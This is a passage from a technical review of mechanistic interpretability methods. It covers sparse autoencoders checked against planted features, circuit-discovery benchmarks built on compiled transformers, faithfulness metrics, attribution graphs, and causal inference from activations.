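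People outside the company that runs a model often have only its logs. A log usually contains the text the model produced, without the activations or the probabilities behind each token. If the model gave one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, the log shows only the token that was picked. Estimating the 60% to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 100 repeated runs, whereas a researcher with the weights can read it directly after one run. An analyst also can't use the logs to distinguish between two internal mechanisms that give every token the same probability. Analysts who have only logs therefore face a true measurement filter, as in EEG and fMRI, but without a physical equation for it.

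## Do learned dictionaries recover features that were planted?

Researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against known features by building artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few of them to make each sample, and train an SAE on the samples. They can then compare the SAE's latents with the features they planted.

Most of these tests generate activations from a = Df, the equation that SAEs assume, much as *NetSim* generates fMRI data from equations that resemble DCM's. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat such a test as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a real network may not follow the equation.

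### What counts as a match

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each planted feature, they find the latent with the highest cosine, and they often count the feature as recovered if that cosine is above 0.8 or 0.9. Some instead report the average of these highest cosines, which is well above zero even by chance. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would average about 0.35.

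One latent can also be the best match for several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prevent this by choosing the one-to-one pairing of latents and features with the highest total similarity.

A latent can point in the right direction and still be active on the wrong inputs, so they also measure how well its activations match the feature's occurrences. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose New York and Los Angeles make up 40% of all mentions of US cities. The earlier latent, which is active on every US city except these two, then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75.

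*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that the two kinds of measure can diverge. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in 8 numbers. The network dropped the 10 least important features and kept 22. An SAE with 128 latents had a close match for all 22, but two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present.

In both cases, two features pointed in opposite directions along one axis, as in the earlier example a = f₁ − f₂. The SAE used one latent for the axis, active only on the positive side. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as researchers often do, so the same latent counted as a match for both features. Keeping the sign would have exposed these two errors without testing when the latent fired.

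### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones, neither of which is known for a real model. They compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of its dictionary.

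When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

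They then varied how often features occurred, from about 1 sample in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With this distribution, the most common 23% of features account for about 90% of all activity, so an SAE that misses the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy.

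The test is hard even for an analyst who knows every direction. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, positive or negative. If 20 features are active with strength 1, their overlaps produce random interference of about 0.45 along the direction of any other feature. This interference rarely reaches 1 for any one feature, but about 3,180 features are absent, so around 40 of them will appear to have a strength of 1 or more.

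Even when all the directions are known, projecting the activations onto them is therefore not enough to tell which features are active. The TopK result shows that an SAE can still learn the directions.

### Lower error with the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, as the three-latent SAE in the previous section did with its spurious third latent. In Bal's experiment, the settings that reconstructed best recovered the fewest features. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs with different numbers of active latents.

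| Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

On average, 1.6 of the 32 original features were active at a time. An SAE that uses up to 13 latents to describe 8 numbers can fit almost any activation, whatever the true features are. A stricter limit on the number of active latents raises the error but leaves fewer ways to fit the data with the wrong directions.

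### Features that occur together

Korznikov and colleagues switched their features on independently of one another, but the properties of real text are not independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and arranged 10,880 of them in a hierarchy. A specific feature, such as one for dogs, can be active only when its more general parent, such as one for animals, is also active. Features with the same parent cannot be active together. Their benchmark also includes weaker correlations between features and large differences in how often features occur.

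The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached an F1 of about 0.88. The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these averaged 0.974. The classifiers used the true labels, which an analyst of a real model doesn't have. The activations therefore contained information that a linear classifier could read, and the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

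The SAEs could not recover every feature, because they had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these sizes because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Having too few latents makes an SAE more likely to mix several features in one latent.

The benchmark also shows that a more powerful encoder can make recovery worse. A matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before looking for the latent that best fits the remainder. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, increasing their overlap, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed them better, but its directions and firing matched the planted features less closely. It was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error.

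Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK came first, with average best cosines of 0.64 and 0.83 in two settings, and Matryoshka SAEs came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. The best design remains uncertain because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report results for plain TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and measures. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, SAEs that explained more variance generally recovered features better. Reconstruction error can therefore help rank SAEs in some settings, but a low error does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

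### Random baselines on real models

Researchers usually judge SAEs trained on real language models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the SAE learning the right features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as well as versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma. The concept score measures how well a single latent identifies a property such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

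| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept score | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with directions near their starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. To calculate this score, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

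No single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every score, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match them is too strong. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 of their comparisons, and it had a significantly higher concept score in 21 and a significantly higher editing score in 20.

The baselines are also only partly random. In the most successful one, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction can meet that limit and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. The other two froze only half of the SAE and trained the rest.

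Some of the scores are insensitive. On Llama, one baseline explained none of the variance and identified concepts no better than chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. A small gap on such a test is weak evidence about whether the trained SAE found real features.

This also weakens Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success with planted features is an artifact of the simple setting. They base it on random versions of TopK scoring close to the trained version on Gemma. If the scores do not distinguish good features from random ones, they cannot show that TopK lost its advantage on a real model.

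### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide a test that combines natural language with known units. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so each MLP's output is exactly a sum of 8 known directions. The neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with similar performance, scoring 0.87 instead of 0.61 on a test like the one above.

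The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of total and active latents. The SAE's directions had an average best cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true ones, and the transcoder's had 0.709. Random directions would score about 0.24.

This result favours transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their attribution graphs. But the transcoder in this test had the same mathematical form as the MLP it imitated, which would not be true in an ordinary language model. Even with that advantage, its average match was well below the 0.8 or 0.9 that researchers often require.

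### Concepts that are not single directions

The tests so far assume that each feature is one direction, but some concepts have a more complicated shape. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a loop, a curved shape they call a manifold. Moving the activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests the model uses the shape.

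An SAE can represent a loop, such as the one formed by the days of the week, in several ways. Two latents could give each day's horizontal and vertical position, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Seven latents could each respond to one day, which they call shattering. In a third case, dilution, many latents respond to overlapping parts of the loop, and no small group of them describes the whole loop.

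The researchers planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Stricter limits led to shattering, and looser limits led to dilution.

Tests of five SAE designs on Llama found mostly dilution, although every SAE analysed explained more than 85% of the variance. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. An analyst who looked at only one of these latents could easily miss that it was part of a representation of time.

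Bhalla and colleagues also developed a method that groups latents by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude one another. It recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They describe it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

### When theory guarantees recovery

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE can recover all the features if they are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active feature. The proof also requires that the SAE have at least as many latents as there are features, and that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. About half the pairs in the test with 3,200 random directions break that last condition.

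They also show that an SAE can misestimate feature strengths when features are less sparse. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The activations are (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third partly cancel. The SAE in their analysis estimates the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

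This is consistent with the TopK SAE's success with 20 active features, because Cui and colleagues require the correct strength of every feature on every input, while the 99.9% figure counts only the feature directions recovered.

To fix this, they propose giving more weight in training to the parts of the activations that seem to mix fewer features. This improved the estimated strengths of planted features when they were not very sparse. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised the interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The higher score is weaker evidence of recovery, because SAEs with nearly random directions also score well on interpretability.

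Another condition concerns the dictionary itself. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a classical requirement for recovering sparse signals:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is any sparse combination of latents, and δ should be small. The requirement prevents two different sparse combinations from producing nearly the same activations. It fails in the earlier three-source example, where z = (1, 1, −1) gives Dz = 0, so no δ below 1 works.

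Checking every possible combination in a large dictionary would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues check only those that arise from pairs of inputs in the data. They prove that, with some further assumptions, separate training runs will then find nearly the same directions and activations. They also show that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate, because two encoders can use the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different ones. Their modified SAEs were more consistent between runs and had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs.

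Runs must agree if they all find the true features, but their agreement doesn't show that any of them has. The SAE with the spurious third latent never has more than one latent active, and with directions of length 1 it still satisfies the weaker, data-based version of the inequality with δ at about 0.7.

### Useful without being unique

Bhalla and colleagues argue that disagreement between SAEs is not always a failure. If a concept is a loop, different sets of latents can describe it equally well, just as different axes can describe the same map. Shi and colleagues say that, despite the known failures, SAE features have helped detect concepts and change a model's behaviour in particular settings.

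The same argument can apply to a causal graph. Suppose part of a network computes the next day of the week by rotating a circle of days by one seventh of a turn. With one latent per day, the graph has seven arrows, each from one day to the next. With two latents for horizontal and vertical position, it has four arrows, because each new coordinate depends on both old ones. The two graphs look different but give the same answer for every day of the week.

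This defence works only if both dictionaries contain all the information about the loop. It fails for an SAE that has missed most of the rare features, because changing the axes cannot restore what the dictionary left out.

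## Do learned graphs recover circuits that were planted?

Finding the right features gives an analyst the nodes of a causal graph, but not the arrows. To check the arrows, researchers need a network whose internal computation they already know. Ordinary training doesn't provide one, because nobody chooses the algorithm a network learns. Researchers therefore write the algorithm first, then build a network that carries it out.

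### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each one can take. It turns operations that treat each token separately into MLPs and those that combine several positions into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights.

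Their main example, frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP computes a variable, is_x, which is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere. An attention head in the next layer averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. The graph has four arrows: from the tokens to is_x, from is_x to frac_prevs, from the position numbers to frac_prevs (the head uses them to determine which tokens came earlier), and from frac_prevs to the output.

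The table shows how the program processes the input "xacx". The last column shows the output if a researcher forces is_x to 1 at the second position.

| Position | Token | is_x | frac_prevs | frac_prevs after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The intervention changes the fraction at that position and every later one. Setting frac_prevs to a new value would not change is_x, so the arrow runs only from is_x to frac_prevs. Anyone who tests a graph-learning method on this model can check whether each arrow is correct.

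The compiled model is much tidier than a trained one. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs, so nothing is in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make such models more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The frac_prevs model still worked well with 6 dimensions. A compressed sorting program also gave nearly perfect answers, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version apparently stored the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

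### Keeping the circuit while changing the weights

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new transformers to follow the compiled programs. During training they run the network on one input but give one component the values it would have on another input. For example, they might run "xacx" with the MLP's values taken from "xxcx". Under the program, the output should then be 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, as in the table, and training penalises any other output.

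This alone does not stop components outside the planned circuit from taking over part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also swapping the values of those components and penalising any change in the output. Of their 86 small models, 85 are based on compiled programs and one is based on a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for a language task. The retrained models' weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinary trained models.

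In the main models, swapping the value of a component outside the planted circuit has little effect on the output. Setting it to zero can have an effect, because the component may still contribute a constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a component in a state it never normally reaches. The ground truth is most reliable for swapping, the intervention used in training.

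### How well do methods find the planted edges?

Most circuit-discovery methods score each connection by how much it affects the output. ACDC replaces the signal along one connection with its value from a different input, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing instead trains a mask that marks which parts to keep.

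Gupta and colleagues compared these methods on 16 of their models. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, although the two had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. But the retrained models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they reached perfect scores. Plain EAP relies on those gradients, so its poor result may partly come from how the researchers planted the circuits.

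The comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a true connection scores higher than a false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing averages 0.5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure on another model with a planted circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions of EAP and EAP-IG score between 0.71 and 0.81 on that model, and a random ranking scores 0.44.

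These scores are well above chance, but a method with such scores can still produce a poor graph when most possible connections are absent. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible connections are real and a method has an AUROC of 0.81. If the method's scores for real and false connections follow bell curves of equal width, finding 5 of the real connections means also accepting about 106 false ones. Recall is then 50%, but precision is below 5%.

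### Learning edges from activations alone

The methods above use interventions or approximations to them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, work from recorded activations alone, as a neuroscientist with a finished brain scan would. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component from the components before it by minimising

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

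X contains the activations of all components over many inputs. The graph has an arrow from component i to component j if the corresponding entry of A is not zero. The penalty on absolute values keeps the number of arrows small.

CircuitLasso takes its formula from causal discovery but avoids the hardest part, inferring which way an arrow points, because it allows arrows only from earlier parts of the network to later ones. Yin and colleagues also don't claim the usual causal guarantees. They acknowledge that relevant causes may be missing from the data and that a transformer is not linear, and they describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies rather than exact causal effects.

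CircuitLasso was tested on the same 16 planted models and on the language-task model. Counting both missing and extra arrows, it averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took about a third as long as EAP-IG. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors but ran more slowly. Missing arrows made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP.

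This shows that regression on activations can compete with methods based on interventions, at least in small models where the order of the layers is known. Whether three errors is a good result depends on the size of the circuit. The frac_prevs graph has four arrows, so a method that drew no arrows would make only four errors.

Another problem is that, in frac_prevs, the input dimension for the letter x and the variable is_x carry the same information. A regression can predict the output equally well from either, so it can't show which one the attention head reads, even with more data. A researcher could find out immediately by changing only is_x.

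Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to the SAE features of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model whose true graph is unknown. One path linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this a spurious correlation that probably comes from words appearing together in the training data. Another arrow ran from eating to hunger, which they describe as seemingly anti-causal. But the graph is supposed to describe the network, which may well use a mention of eating as evidence that a text is about hunger. We can't tell from the meanings of the words whether either arrow is wrong, but we could find out by intervening on the earlier feature.

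### Explaining a circuit that is already known

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can work out what each component of a circuit does. The benchmark uses 84 of the planted circuits and labels each of their 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. In frac_prevs, for instance, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". The agent receives the correct circuit at the start, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find edges.

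For each component, the agent looks at the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal by intervening. If the test fails, the agent proposes another role. The table gives the results for four models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct account of the task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
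| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The score for roles is inflated because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 0.44. Agents could also guess the task from the example inputs and outputs they received, without understanding the circuit. The descriptions are a stricter test of whether the agent understood the mechanism, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses but failed later because they ran incomplete tests, wrote broken code or left questions unresolved.

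The benchmark's circuits are small, with an average of 1.94 components. In a case study on an ordinary trained model, Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers. That result is encouraging, but the answers were judged against other researchers' published explanation, not a planted program.

### Tracing a mechanism found by other means

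*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a 2025 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, also uses published research as its standard. It applies Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph method to GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had used interventions to find MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Nobody planted this mechanism, and the earlier research only partly explains it.

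Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. It showed many features, mostly in later layers, leading from the token "11" to the position where the model predicts the next number. Several of the most influential ones favoured large numbers. Goodfire regards this as a successful replication, and the method did find relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments.

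The graph showed the comparison itself less well. To prefer years after the starting year, the model has to treat 1711 and 1790 differently. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. One influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others, which had no clear equivalent in the earlier account, favoured even numbers or multiples of 5.

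Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain some of this. A graph for 1711 will tend to include features that are active for 11, and many narrow features for different years could together produce the general rule. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Goodfire also looked only at features at the final position, so it didn't trace how information about the starting year got there. It judged features by their direct contribution to the output, which leaves out their effects on one another.

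We therefore can't say which account is right where the two disagree. The neuron account may simplify a messy mechanism, or the transcoder may have split a simple one into many pieces. With a planted circuit for comparison, we could have told which was the case.

### What faithfulness scores measure instead

For natural models, researchers usually ask whether a circuit can reproduce the behaviour by itself. Mueller and colleagues use four such models and four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In a task called indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with its values from a different prompt, and then measures

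faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that fits the other prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component set to its value on the other prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for "nothing" and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

A circuit can score 1 on this measure even if most of its connections are irrelevant, because adding a useless connection doesn't change the score. It can also score 1 while leaving out a second route that the full model uses. The score therefore measures neither precision nor recall.

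MIB repeats the measurement at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Both scores depend heavily on large circuits, because circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range.

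A circuit can also score higher on CPR by behaving unlike the model. In the shared task, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, although the full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition. The circuits left out components that work against the correct answer. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticise CPR because this overshoot raises the score, whereas CMD penalises it.

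Arad and colleagues ran the shared task, an open competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Some combined the scores of several existing methods, and one discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the same task. Several entries had a CMD of 0.01 or 0.02 on IOI, which is close to perfect. None of the entries has a score on the model with the planted circuit, but some of the older methods do.

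| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| EAP, replacing with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| EAP, replacing with values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

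EAP with average values came second at finding the planted edges but was by far the least faithful of the four real methods. This is partly because the faithfulness test uses values from another prompt, which favors methods that do the same. The planted scores also come from only one small model. Still, the table gives little reason to treat a low CMD as evidence that a method has found the right edges.

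MIB also tests whether features match variables that a task should require, such as the position of the correct answer. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained with labels for the variable did best. A graph of SAE features may therefore have unsuitable nodes, regardless of how its arrows are drawn.

### One mechanism can give many circuits

If two components of a network can do the same job, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Suppose the output is the larger of A and B, and both always carry the same value. A method that prunes one component at a time will delete whichever it tests first, then keep the other because the output now depends on it. The two possible circuits share no components, yet both reproduce the output perfectly.

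GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. On IOI, one group of attention heads copies the correct name to the output, and another group takes over if the first fails. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each group's effect in the usual way, the backups scored 0.74 and the main group only 0.14. They then held later components at their normal values so that these couldn't compensate, and averaged over different choices of components to hold. The main group's score rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. An intervention can therefore give a misleading ranking when the rest of the network can compensate for it.

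In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined how much circuits vary in practice. They gave five Pythia language models a simple copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and the model has to produce D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

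Circuits for rare and common tokens differed, although the models seemed to process both in similar ways. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Even when tokens were equally common, repeated extractions gave different circuits. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, and their tests correctly detected the difference.

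They also found a flaw in a common way of testing circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the method selected only one of those connections. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. The more generous test can support a claim that certain components matter, but not claims about individual connections.

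### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Circuit discovery can also produce the opposite error, in which two circuits appear as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks and ran EAP-IG as if they came from one task. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. About 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two.

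This may happen by accident when researchers assume that a task has only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or asking about a different position in a list. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

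A failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since a circuit limited to 5% of the connections may lack something both variants need. Overlap between circuits didn't help much in deciding whether the mechanisms differ, because two circuits can overlap about as much whether or not they work on each other's inputs. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

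### Choices that change the comparison

Even the measured overlap depends on how researchers calculate it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs that followed fixed rules but varied in their names and irrelevant details. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had set 75% of the weights to zero.

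The overlap between the two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. Many heads had equal scores, so the models could appear to share important heads just because ties were broken the same way in both. If all 1,024 heads in each model tied, always taking the ten lowest-numbered heads would give perfect agreement, while random choices would share only about 0.1 heads on average. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance.

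Some comparisons were more reliable. Sheng and Fu found the same ranking of circuit sizes across different kinds of training when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. In one model, removing the components that appeared only in circuits for multi-step proofs reduced accuracy on those proofs but had little effect on single-step ones. This is better evidence for a difference in function than overlap between circuits alone, because it comes from changing the network and observing the result.

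### Features near the cutoff

The way TopK SAEs choose their features is another source of instability in attribution graphs. Suppose one keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50. If an intervention in an earlier layer raises the third feature's score by 0.05, that feature's activation jumps from 0 to 0.55 and the second feature's drops from 0.52 to 0. A standard attribution graph includes only the features that were active at the start, so it predicts neither change.

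*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that this happens often. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. In a plain ReLU SAE, where features rise gradually from zero, they accounted for only about 5%, so the problem depends on the SAE's design.

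Li proposes a simple correction that predicts the change in every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and then chooses the highest scores again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

The correction made the graph a better description of the SAE but did not improve predictions of what the language model would do. On a grammar task, the corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting how an intervention would change the model's choice of verb. When Li converted the features that switched on and off back into activations, they implied a larger change than the one that took place in the model.

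## Can activations alone fix the direction of the arrows, or are interventions needed?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether a perfect recording is enough to draw a causal graph. They used a simulated MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles, and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse a brain. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

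Some transistors switched most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to certain images. But Jonas and Kording examined five of these transistors closely and found that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that both the switching and the brightness changed with the stage of the game. The recording had no noise and included every transistor, so concluding that these five directly set the brightness would be purely an error of inference.

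Jonas and Kording also ran Granger tests between five regions of the chip. The tests correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results. But in Donkey Kong the tests linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. These errors are harder to interpret because Jonas and Kording first averaged the transistors' activity in each region and smoothed it over time to imitate brain recordings, which may have caused some of the errors.

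The interventions gave correct results that were easy to misinterpret. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and found that disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting, disabling any of 1,565 stopped none, and disabling any of 186 stopped exactly one. Calling one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because each performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that has no special connection to the game.

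### What the order of layers leaves open

A causal graph is identifiable if the data and the assumptions rule out every other graph. In the earlier example from Weichwald and Peters, two graphs with opposite arrows between Z₁ and Z₂ produced the same data. Layer order prevents this ambiguity within one run of a neural network, but other ambiguities remain.

Suppose a network computes A in one layer, B in the next, and then an output C. In every recording, B equals A and C equals 3A. The table shows three ways the network might compute C.

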